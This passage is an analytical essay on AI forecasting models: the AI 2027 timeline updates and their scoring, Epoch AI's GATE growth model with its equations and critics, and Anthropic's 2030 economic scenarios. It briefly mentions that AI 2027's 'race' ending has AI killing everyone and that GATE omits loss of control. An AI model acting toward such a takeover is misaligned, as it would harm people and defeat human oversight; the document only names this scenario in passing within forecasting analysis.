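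Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2 and the Automated Coder's at 20, so uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at five months each, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The result depends heavily on present uplift, for which the evidence is poor. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because enthusiastic users were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, probably an overestimate. Starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030, and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027.

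Kokotajlo found it encouraging that estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because one person chose all the inputs and they feed into the same model. The team acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

The August update also made all the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible. Team members had previously disagreed, without fully realizing it, about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI development. The newer dates are closer to projections and aren't exactly comparable with the older ones.

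### The November 2026 update

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Lifland's forecast had moved by more than two years in three months, and the new forecast was for a harder milestone.

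The largest reason was a METR investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined index of AI tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

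The 80% is the weakest part of this calculation. If AI instead accounted for half of the acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.45. Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because the public report omits the evidence for its conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

The AI Futures Model did badly when tested against this estimate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs that matched the new figure, and these gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. This procedure is right if the equations are correct and events have taken an unlikely course, but such a large miss is also evidence that the equations are wrong. The team considered several explanations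 and reached no firm conclusion. Simpler extrapolations, which don't need the full model, mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These seem more trustworthy than the February 2027 date, though several use the same kind of evidence from inside Anthropic.

### Comparing the story with events

People can check AI 2027's dated events before its main prediction comes due. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story. At that rate, developments that take ten months in the story would take about fifteen. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

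The percentage depends on how the scorers combine the predictions. The 65% figure gives weight to categories of prediction, while the mean of the individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. By August the estimate was 70–90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The scenario's writers did all of this scoring and decided which predictions to drop as too old or too hard to assess.

The AI 2027 team does report its failures. In the story, the Chinese government has brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026 and made a major effort to acquire compute, but the team saw no sign of this. The story's leading company can protect itself against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the team doubts that the real companies can. The team's biggest error, at least by the survey it had chosen as a measure, was its forecast of how much the public would care about AI. Its forecasts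 about technology were better. The story puts China's best models about six months behind the leader, and the real gap was four months according to one index.

In August, AI's contribution to the speed of research lagged well behind most of the other measures. By November, it was five months ahead of the scenario, according to METR's estimate. Some of that reversal may be real acceleration, but much of it probably comes from switching from one uncertain estimate to another.

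### What validation would require

Sarma and colleagues, the RAND team, found that few forecasts about advanced AI have known outcomes yet and that benchmarks quickly become outdated. They also found that forecasts are often not independent of one another and can change what they predict. They call for independent validation of the models, with the kind of scrutiny climate models receive.

All four problems affect AI 2027. No Automated Coder had arrived by the November update, so only intermediate predictions could be scored. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would soon stop measuring time horizons because long tasks cost so much to test, and METR has since stopped updating its chart. Forecasters also rely on one another's judgment. For example, Kokotajlo chose a five-month doubling time for uplift partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

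The team's forecasts could also speed up or slow down the AI development they predict. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks, and its authors gave talks at places including OpenAI. A vivid account of a race might persuade companies or governments to join one. The authors' November update instead urges an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened, nobody could test the forecast dates, because they assume no deliberate slowdown.

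Hindcasts are of limited help because METR's original series had just 11 data points, while titotal counted as many as 14 parameters in the more complicated method. A good fit to the past therefore proves very little. A bad fit is more informative, as the bug showed, and an outsider was able to find that bug because the code was public. FutureSearch's separate estimates were also useful, but they went into the same equations, so they tested the numbers and not the model's structure. To test the structure, independent teams would have to build different models, run them on the same inputs, and record their predictions for the next year's uplift or test scores before the results came in.

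### Where the numbers stop

The AI Futures Model calculates how well AI can do AI research. Its developers describe the next step, estimating AI's ability at other kinds of work from its research ability, as very rough. The model has no equations for elections, laws, war or public opinion.

The forecasts account for politics through manual adjustments. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters moved their overall date back by about a year, mainly because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, or companies might have setbacks or other priorities. These events would have very different effects, but the forecasters did not calculate the one-year delay from any of them.

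Kokotajlo and colleagues based the story's political events on their own judgment, expert feedback, and wargames in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. A wargame can reveal a reaction that nobody had considered, but not how often real governments would react that way.

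AI 2027 has two endings, a "race" ending written first and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending added later as a branch from roughly the same premises. AI kills everyone in the first and people survive in the second, largely because of what governments decide. The supplements on compute, timelines and takeoff fit both endings equally well.

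## GATE, a model linking AI investment to economic growth

The AI 2027 models stop at AI's ability to do AI research. GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, links spending on AI to the output of the world economy. The research group Epoch AI released it in March 2025 and calls it an integrated assessment model, the term climate economists use for DICE.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a loop in which investment in chips and research increases the supply of compute. AI trained on that compute can do more tasks, so the economy produces more, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Epoch AI calls the results "conditional forecasts" rather than its own forecasts, which makes them projections, and it trusts the general pattern much more than the figures.

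### From investment to effective compute

The first of GATE's three modules turns money into effective compute, which is the amount of calculation available for AI, adjusted for how well software uses it:

$$C = Q \times S$$

Here $Q$ is the number of calculations the world's AI chips can do in a year, and $S$ is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025. If a new training method halves the number of calculations needed for the same result, $S$ doubles and so does $C$.

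The stock of chips grows with investment and shrinks as chips fail:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = I \times H - 0.3\,Q$$

$I$ is the value of the new chips at normal prices, and $H$ is the number of calculations per year that one dollar of chips can do, starting at about $10^{18}$. Better hardware improves only new chips, while better software improves every chip already running. An economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI thought no earlier economic model had made this distinction.

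Research spending raises both $H$ and $S$. For software, the growth rate is

$$g_S = \theta\, S^{-\phi} R^{\lambda}$$

where $R$ is yearly research spending and $\theta$ fits the equation to recent progress. The exponent $-\phi$ makes each improvement harder to find than the last. With the default $\lambda$ of 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. Growth also slows as software approaches a ceiling, by default 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency. Epoch admits that this ceiling is "highly speculative".

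Chip factories take about two years to build, so the model makes rapid expansion expensive. If $g$ is the number of new chips in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the default settings multiply their average price by

$$\frac{(1+2g)^4 - 1}{8g}.$$

Adding as many chips in a year as already exist therefore costs 10 times the normal price per chip, and adding three times as many costs 100 times.

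### From compute to automated tasks

Developers can use effective compute to train AI or to run it. Training determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute left for running it determines how many copies can work on them. AI can also do harder tasks if it spends longer on each one. With GATE's default settings, this has the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 300.

After that adjustment, GATE converts training compute, $C_a$, into the share of all economic tasks that AI can do, $f$:

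$$f = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{\log_{10} C_a - 30.6}{36.5 - 30.6}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute between $10^{30.6}$ and $10^{36.5}$ operations automates another 15% of all tasks. Below that range, the automated share stays at 10%, and above it, AI can do every task.

The evidence for these numbers is weak. Epoch AI chose the 10% to make the model match the share of world output now spent on running AI. The compute needed for full automation comes from a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra, based partly on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Epoch considers anything from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ plausible. The straight line between the two ends is a simplification. With the default figures, training compute has to grow about 200 million-fold from the start of 2025 before AI can do every task.

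GATE then divides the compute available for running AI by the amount needed for one "digital worker", meaning enough AI to match one person at a task. The amount needed ranges from $10^{15}$ operations a year for the easiest tasks, such as reading printed characters, to $10^{24}$ for the hardest. The $10^{28}$ operations a year available at the start could support ten trillion digital workers on the easiest tasks but only ten thousand on the hardest, even if AI could already do them.

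### From tasks to output

The third module combines human and digital workers into effective labour, $N$, and then combines that with capital, $K$, to get world output, $Y$:

$$N = \left(\int_0^1 n_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad Y = A\,N^{0.65}K^{0.35}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of workers of either kind on task $i$, and $A$ is a constant for all other technology. The substitution parameter, $\rho$, measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Its default is −0.65, and a negative value means that the tasks complement each other. A shortage in one task then limits the total, as when a builder has unlimited bricks but only one bricklayer. Economists call this bottleneck a Baumol effect. In Epoch AI's example, with $\rho = -0.5$, unlimited labour on a third of all tasks multiplies the total by only 2.25.

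An imaginary planner then divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research to maximise an average household's welfare over time. The planner normally knows in advance how automation will unfold. The problem is too hard to solve exactly, so a program repeatedly adjusts the planner's choices until it finds no further improvement.

One round of the loop might look like this. The starting share of tasks, the growth in compute and the investment rate are illustrative, but the conversions between them use GATE's default settings.

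| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute (before = 1) | 1 | 10 |
| Tasks AI can do | 20% | 35% |
| People per remaining task (before = 1) | 1 | 1.23 |
| Effective labour (before = 1) | 1 | 1.69 |
| World output per year | $110 trillion | $155 trillion |
| AI investment at 20% of output | $22 trillion | $31 trillion |

Suppose investment gives the world five times as many chips and software that is twice as efficient, so effective compute and training compute both rise tenfold. AI can now do another 15% of tasks, which reduces the share left to people from 80% to 65%. People spread over the remaining tasks, so each task gets 80 ÷ 65 = 1.23 times as many workers. If digital workers are so plentiful that automated tasks never limit output, effective labour rises by a factor of $1.23^{1+1/0.65}$, or 1.69. Output rises by a factor of $1.69^{0.65}$, or 1.41, even with no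 new capital. The planner then has $9 trillion a year more to invest in AI.

Another tenfold increase in compute would raise output by up to 54%, compared with 41% the first time, because another 15% of tasks is a larger share of the tasks people still do. Growth therefore speeds up as automation proceeds, as long as people can keep increasing compute tenfold.

### What the default run gives

With GATE's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can pass 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI has automated 50–70% of tasks. Epoch AI found that even under conservative assumptions, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

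The investment figures are even more extreme. In the default run, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. Epoch estimates that actual spending on AI compute in 2024 was about $200 billion, and it uses that figure to set up the model. The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would be worth paying for early.

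Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They tried to make the model's projections less extreme with three optional features. One lowers the return on research, to reflect that companies can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Another makes investors unsure how much AI can automate. The third prevents workers from changing tasks, even when AI takes over theirs.

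The research feature barely changed investment in the first year. Adding a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks reduced investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three features switched on, growth was 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest years of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

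The uncertainty feature lets investors doubt that AI can do everything, but the most optimistic possibility they consider always turns out to be right. The feature therefore shows only what happens when investors are cautious about AI that does go on to automate everything. To see what happens if AI stalls at 80% of tasks, a user has to rule out anything higher from the start.

Epoch AI's example of how investors learn also contains a mistake. The investors start with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, 30% that it stops at 80%, and 20% that it never stops. Once AI passes the halfway point, Epoch splits the discarded 50% equally between the other two outcomes and gets 55% and 45%. Under ordinary probability and the rule in the model's own equations, the remaining chances would stay in proportion, giving 60% and 40%.

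### How much bottlenecks matter

Potlogea and Ho conclude that bottlenecks between tasks slow growth less than they had expected. The production equations partly support this, but they also show where it fails. Suppose the share of tasks that AI can do rises from 10% to 50%, digital workers are unlimited in those tasks, and capital stays the same. Output can then rise at most by

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{k},$$

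where $k$ is $0.65\,(1 + 1/|\rho|)$ if people can change tasks freely and $0.65/|\rho|$ if they can't. The table uses the default $\rho$ and the two ends of the range that Epoch allows.

| Substitution parameter | Highest output if people can change tasks | Highest output if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (weak bottlenecks) | 9.9 times | 6.8 times |
| −0.65 (default) | 2.6 times | 1.8 times |
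| −5 (strong bottlenecks) | 1.6 times | 1.08 times |

In the bottom right-hand cell, automating half of all work raises output by only 8%, or about 12% once capital has adjusted. Automating 90% would raise it by only a third before capital adjusted. Both assumptions in that cell are extreme, and Potlogea and Ho's test of all three features kept the default $\rho$. But GATE can produce modest growth for a long time if bottlenecks are strong enough, and the outcome then depends on whether AI can do the last few tasks.

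The exponent in the equation for chip prices also matters. When it is 3, doubling the stock of chips in a year costs about 4 times the normal price, compared with about 24 times when it is 5. The exponent probably matters less than the settings Epoch AI has found most important, which are the compute needed for full automation, the range of compute over which automation happens, and the returns to hardware and software research.

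Two outside economists, Benzell and Fradkin (2025), changed some of these settings on their podcast, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They narrowed the range over which automation happens, so that it started later and then went faster. Under the automation equation, AI then needed about 40 times more compute before it could do any new tasks, but the surge in growth came only one year later, in 2028. This suggests that training compute in the early years of GATE's default run grows around 40-fold a year, whereas training compute for leading systems has historically grown four- to sixfold a year.

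Benzell also raised the compute needed for full automation to the highest value the website accepted and still got 10% growth in 2030. He objected that a model should at least allow for a future without a takeoff. The table shows that GATE's equations allow for one, but raising the compute requirement was not enough to produce it.

### How closely GATE resembles a climate model

GATE is structured much like DICE, which also has one world economy and a planner who divides output between present consumption and investment.

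| Role | Climate model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | Emit greenhouse gases | Spend money on chips and AI research |
| What builds up | Carbon dioxide in the air | Effective compute |
| The resulting change | Warming | A larger share of tasks that AI can do |
| Effect on the economy | Damage function | Production function |
| Feedback | Damage leaves less to invest | Extra output leaves more to invest |
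| Harm from the technology or pollution | Lost output | None |

In GATE, investment corresponds to emissions in a climate model, and the share of tasks AI can do corresponds to warming. Once automation has started, GATE by default automates about 4.6% of all tasks for each doubling of effective compute. The climate equivalent is the warming from each doubling of carbon dioxide, which scientists can estimate from physics and more than a century of temperature records. No comparable record exists for GATE's number, which depends on where Epoch placed the two endpoints of a line.

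Effective compute is also partly like radiative forcing, because GATE uses it to combine better chips, more chips and better software in one unit. Unlike forcing, however, it is not a physical quantity. A technique that lets AI do old tasks with less compute and one that makes new tasks possible can add the same amount of effective compute, although the second could have a much larger effect on the economy.

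In GATE, the production function takes the place of DICE's damage function, but AI raises output whereas warming lowers it. An overestimate of output in DICE also raises emissions, warming and damage, which partly corrects the error. In GATE, the same error leads the planner to invest more in AI, which raises output further and makes the error grow. However, GATE includes its feedback from the start, unlike most of the detailed models behind climate scenarios.

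GATE lacks several features of climate models. It has no equivalent of the conservation of carbon, which helps climate modellers find mistakes. It has no regions, so it can't show one country gaining at another's expense. It also has no equation for accidents, misuse, war or loss of control over AI. Users can limit the size of training runs to represent regulation, but because the model includes no harm for the limit to prevent, the limit can only make the model's household worse off. Similarly, if DICE had no damage function, its optimal policy would be to spend nothing on cutting emissions.

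GATE can fairly be called an "integrated assessment model" because it joins computer science to economics in one set of equations. But its assessment covers very little, leaving out wages, prices, interest rates and unemployment. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, estimates several of these from assumed AI capabilities.

### The planner and the missing $25 trillion

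Companies and governments invested far less than $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations, including companies' inability to capture all the benefits, fear of future regulation or taxes, and doubt about the cost of automating physical work. They also accept that investors may see flaws in the model. Still, they treat the gap as some evidence that, leaving aside possible harms, the world invests too little in AI.

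That inference seems weak. It requires an independent reason to trust the model's estimate of the returns, and the first year of results is a reason to doubt it. Investor caution alone does not easily explain a fiftyfold or hundredfold error in investment, especially when the model still puts investment at 15% of world output after Epoch adds uncertainty.

Benzell and Fradkin trace part of the problem to the planner, since no single household decides how much the world saves. People save differently at different ages, governments can borrow heavily, and AI companies may duplicate one another's training runs. Full automation would also move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. Benzell had asked for a savings rate that users could set themselves, and would have preferred that to a planner.

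This suggestion also seems useful for testing the model. Climate scientists learned more from old projections once they separated errors about emissions from errors about physics. Similarly, if users could enter the amounts people actually invested after 2025, they could check whether GATE's compute and automation equations fit what followed. Without this option, ordinary growth in 2027 would be weak evidence about those equations, because the investment behind the 23% projection never happened.

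### Objections to the tasks and the growth rates

In GATE, AI can eventually do every task on a fixed list. The model doesn't distinguish office work from physical work, and Epoch AI acknowledges that software will often need robots or other equipment before it can replace people. Benzell and Fradkin point out that 23% growth would have to include people who mine by hand or clean houses. They put the odds of such growth at about one in a thousand before discussing the model, and hardly changed that estimate afterwards.

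They also object that GATE uses one substitution parameter for every pair of tasks, when nobody knows how well, for example, trimming hedges can substitute for driving a bus. Benzell advises users to choose stronger bottlenecks than seem right on average, because the few tasks that an economy can't do without will hold it back even if most others are easy to replace. This would move the results towards the bottom row of the table above.

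The economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI admired the model but also worried about this parameter, for a different reason. People's relationship with AI will probably change as AI improves. For example, a system might first do routine work for experienced staff and later supervise or replace them. Letting $\rho$ change over time could alter even the general pattern of the results. The reviewer also noted that the model leaves out new kinds of work people might take up. The reviewer added that AI research can harm outsiders as well as benefit them, so companies may not be underinvesting in it.

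Other economists find that bottlenecks limit growth far more. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a model by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

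Greenblatt, an AI researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch, thinks it is much too conservative. In GATE, AI speeds up AI research only by making the world richer, so that people can spend more on it, and not by doing the research faster or better than people would. He considers such assumptions "fatal" because they amount to ignoring superhuman AI. The most aggressive preset on GATE's website was much slower than his rough median forecast for AI takeoff. The AI Futures Model has the opposite gap, since it leaves out the wider economy.

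Potlogea and Ho concede that GATE can't represent a rapid software-only takeoff as people usually imagine one. Users can make software improve by several orders of magnitude in a year, but only if the economy grows by more than 1,000% a year. GATE also holds all technology outside AI constant, so AI never invents a better battery or a cheaper way to run a factory. Including such inventions would make growth even faster.

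Their general reply is that criticism from both directions should make people on both sides less confident. They argue against giving explosive growth this century less than a 1% or more than a 99% chance, and recommend moderate optimism about growth. The case against extreme confidence is reasonable, but criticism from both sides doesn't show that the truth is near the model's results, since the omissions differ in size and could matter at different times. For example, a lack of robots might hold growth back in the 2020s, while the inventions the model leaves out could matter more in the 2040s.

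Potlogea and Ho also worry that repeatedly adding bottlenecks to lower the model's growth forecasts may force it to give an expected answer. That is a danger, but leaving a bottleneck out can predetermine the answer just as easily. Evidence about how easily people change jobs, or how much one task delays another, would be a better guide to which bottlenecks to include than whether the resulting growth rate looks sensible.

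### The end of automation, and changes since release

GATE is least reliable near full automation. In the model, training AI is useful mainly because it lets AI take over more human tasks, so the planner stops training it once no human tasks are left to automate. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI might by then do valuable work that people can't, which would make more training worthwhile. It expects the model to predict poorly from about this point onwards. This also limits confidence in the finding that growth becomes explosive around full automation even with all three optional features switched on.

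The program that searches for the planner's best choices can also fail. An earlier version of Epoch AI's documentation advised users who got a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changed a lot. The website checks for such failures, but Epoch still warns that some combinations of settings give unreliable results.

Epoch does not appear to have released a second version of GATE. The current documentation has the same main default settings as the original release. In March 2025, Epoch promised a detailed technical analysis of the results, and Potlogea and Ho published their shorter discussion that June. The documentation still lists as future work a more realistic treatment of technology outside AI and a sensitivity analysis, which would show systematically how much each setting changes the results.

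## Anthropic's three economic scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published a newer model than GATE in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper of the Anthropic Institute. Its user specifies what AI will be able to do, whereas GATE calculates this from investment in AI. The model then calculates how those abilities would affect output, wages and jobs in the United States up to 2030.

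Anthropic develops and sells the Claude models, so it has a financial interest in what people expect of AI. The economists say their views aren't necessarily the company's, but several of their inputs come from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. They publish every equation, so other economists can rebuild the model and change what they disagree with. The results are projections, and the economists attach no probabilities to their three scenarios.

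### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Anthropic's public website for the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, explains it using a nurse's working day. AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions (augmentation) or chart a patient's vital signs without her (automation). She may also get a new task, such as checking how well an AI triages patients. The model counts each time a task is done separately, because one ward may use AI for charting while the next does not.

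In the model, AI affects only the tasks of workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), who make up 62.4% of American workers. It does not affect the work of everyone else, from cooks to electricians. This division of workers is coarse. Nurses fall into the cognitive group, yet the website gives nursing as an example of a job that a displaced programmer might move into.

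Three quantities determine how much AI raises productivity: the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect ($m$), the share of those tasks for which people actually use it ($d$), and the gain each time they do ($a$, in logarithms). Together they give

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx 0.6 \times m \times d \times a,$$

where TFP, total factor productivity, is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and 0.6 is the share of income that goes to workers. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of those, and each use has a gain of 0.45, which makes the work about 57% more productive. The product is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%.

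Output rises by more than that, because automation hands tasks to machines and investors respond by building more machines. To a first approximation,

$$\Delta \ln Y \approx mda + (1-\rho)\psi md - \tfrac{1}{2}\psi mda - \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta \ln r.$$

Here $\psi$ is the fraction of AI's work that it does without a person, $\rho$ is the number of new human tasks for each automated one, and $r$ is the rental price of capital. The second term is the work that moves to machines. The third accounts for people spending less on automated work as it gets cheaper, and the fourth accounts for capital becoming more expensive. In the substantial scenario, the terms add up to 0.054 + 0.068 − 0.020 − 0.015 = 0.087, or about 9%. The full model, which also includes the output lost while people are between jobs, gives 8.3%.

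Employers outside cognitive work then want to expand their staff by roughly

$$(1-\rho)\psi md + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\psi)mda.$$

The first term represents people whose tasks AI has taken over, minus those who get new tasks. The second represents people no longer needed because their colleagues work faster with AI. Neither term can be negative at the model's settings, so cognitive employment can only shrink. Some outside economists who commented on a draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. They disagree with the model's equations, so choosing a different scenario cannot settle the question.

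Unemployment arises because wages adjust slowly and workers move slowly between the two groups of jobs. Each year, cognitive wages move only halfway toward the level at which everyone would keep a job, and firms lay off workers they don't need at the higher wage. Those workers search for jobs in both groups, but a search outside their own group is only a fraction $\mu$ as effective. To estimate $\mu$ in normal times, Korinek and colleagues used records of unemployed Americans who found work in 2010–19. Of those from cognitive jobs, 19% crossed into the other group, and 11% crossed the other way, so the odds of crossing were 0.23 and 0.12. Multiplying these odds cancels out the difference in how fast the groups hire, and the square root of the product gives an estimate of 0.17 for $\mu$.

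| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect in 2030 (14% in mid-2026) | 20% | 30% | 50% | Claude use by occupation; ratings of which tasks AI could do |
| Share of those done with AI in 2030 (10% in mid-2026) | 20% | 40% | 60% | Surveys of firms for 2026; assumption for 2030 |
| Gain per use in 2030, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Field trials and leading firms for 2026; assumption for 2030 |
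| Fraction of AI's work done without a person | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | How people use Claude now, for the lower values |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | American history since 1987, for the modest value |
| Effectiveness of searching in the other group | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Job moves in 2010–19, for the modest value |
| Monthly share of wanted new posts that employers advertise | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Assumption |

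The economists started from about a quarter of their publisher's most flattering estimate of the gain per use, which was 1.6 and came from conversations with Claude. But the evidence mostly describes the present, and nearly everything that makes the most disruptive scenario extreme is an assumption.

### The three results

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
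| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
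| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario adds slightly more to GDP than the economist Daron Acemoglu's low estimate. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030, equivalent to nearly half of today's cognitive work. In GATE's default run, the economy grows more than 20% a year at that level of automation.

The 15.4% is growth in a single year. The model's curves imply that AI's share of all tasks rises from about 17% to 30% during 2029. Growth would have to slow once AI was doing most cognitive work, because the model includes no other work for AI to do.

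Most of the difference in GDP between the scenarios appears after 2027, so GDP is a poor early guide to which one is under way. The scenarios' inputs, such as the share of all tasks done by AI, diverge sooner. By the start of 2028, that share would be roughly 2%, 4% or 7%, depending on the scenario, and researchers might be able to distinguish these levels by surveying firms and workers.

The most striking result of the extreme scenario is that workers as a whole gain almost nothing. Set output without AI at 1, and workers receive 0.60 of it. With AI, output is 1.32 and workers receive 45% of it:

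$$0.45 \times 1.32 \approx 0.60.$$

Owners of capital receive the rest, about 0.73 instead of 0.40. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less, because fewer of them have jobs and those jobs pay less. Other workers together gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. Fully compensating the cognitive group would take about 9% of GDP a year, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined.

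The near-perfect balance results partly from the model's assumption that the stock of capital grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. The economists chose this figure partly by judgment, and nobody has measured it for this purpose. If capital grew by only 1%, workers as a group would receive 41.2% of an output of 1.213, or 0.50, a sixth less than without AI. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, workers would receive 49.1% of 1.433, or 0.70, a sixth more than without AI.

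The unemployment figure is just as sensitive. If cognitive wages adjusted at once, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed in the extreme scenario, but their pay would be 42% lower than without AI. If wages hardly adjusted, their pay would be 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% of them would be unemployed. It is therefore much safer to conclude from the table that cognitive workers would be badly hurt than that 18% of them would be unemployed.

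The three scenarios also raise AI's capability and its disruptiveness together, so they leave out the case where AI is highly disruptive but less capable. Korinek and colleagues tested this case in a footnote, with AI as capable as in the substantial scenario but as disruptive as in the extreme one, and with capital slow to respond. GDP rises by only 7.2%. Because the gain is so small, compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of it, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario.

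### Capability pathways as inputs

On the website, readers can enter their own expectations and see the economy that follows. In effect they supply a capability pathway, a stated course of AI abilities over time. They choose where AI will be in 2030, and the model draws the path from a common starting point in mid-2026. For the share of tasks that AI can affect, the path is an S-curve,

$$m_t = \frac{0.624}{1 + e^{-\kappa(t - t_m)}},$$

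with all cognitive work as its ceiling. The model sets the steepness $\kappa$ and the midpoint $t_m$ so that the curve passes through 0.14 in mid-2026 and the reader's figure at the start of 2030.

Climate modellers do much the same when they take a path of emissions as given. This approach lets people who disagree about AI use the same economic model and see whether their disagreement matters.

However, a "share of tasks" depends on how somebody lists and weighs the tasks, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide means the same thing to everyone. The model has no equation that converts compute or one of METR's time horizons into such a share. Readers must also specify how widely people will use AI, how often it will work alone, how much time it will save and how long displaced workers will need to find jobs. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: capability, deployment and societal transformation.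 The reader supplies the first and most of the second, and the model calculates only the economic part of the third.

The chain also runs in only one direction, like the one behind the climate scenarios. In Anthropic's scenarios, an economy that is a third richer does not lead to more investment in improving AI, and 12% unemployment does not slow AI adoption.

### What 10,980 Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also used the model to calculate what the public's beliefs about AI imply for the economy. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult put five questions to 10,980 US adults, weighting the sample to match the adult population. One question listed eight tasks, from writing routine emails to the hardest, making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI would do each as well as a skilled professional. For the hardest task, 39% expected AI to make such a discovery by 2030,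 while 40% said it never would.

| Question | How the answer becomes an input | Median input |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the eight tasks will AI be able to do by 2030? | Share of tasks × 0.95 × 0.62 | 0.44 |
| For what share of the tasks it can do will people use it at work? | Midpoint of the chosen range | 0.40 |
| Who will do each of five tasks? | Average: AI alone counts 1, AI with a person checking ½, a person with AI's help 0 | 0.47 |
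| How long does a suitable task take with AI? | Logarithm of the speed-up | 0.44 |
| How many months will a displaced worker need to find a job in a new occupation? | 0.17 × 3 ÷ months | 0.064 |

The 0.62 in the first row is cognitive work's share of the economy's tasks, and the 0.95 allows for some of that work always needing a person. Someone who ticks six of the eight tasks therefore gets 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.44. The three months in the last row is the length of a normal job search, so the median answer means about eight months.

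The economists ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered every question about 2030. The median result was GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the gain in GDP ranged from 3% to 19%. None of the respondents had forecast GDP, so these figures are projections from their beliefs about AI.

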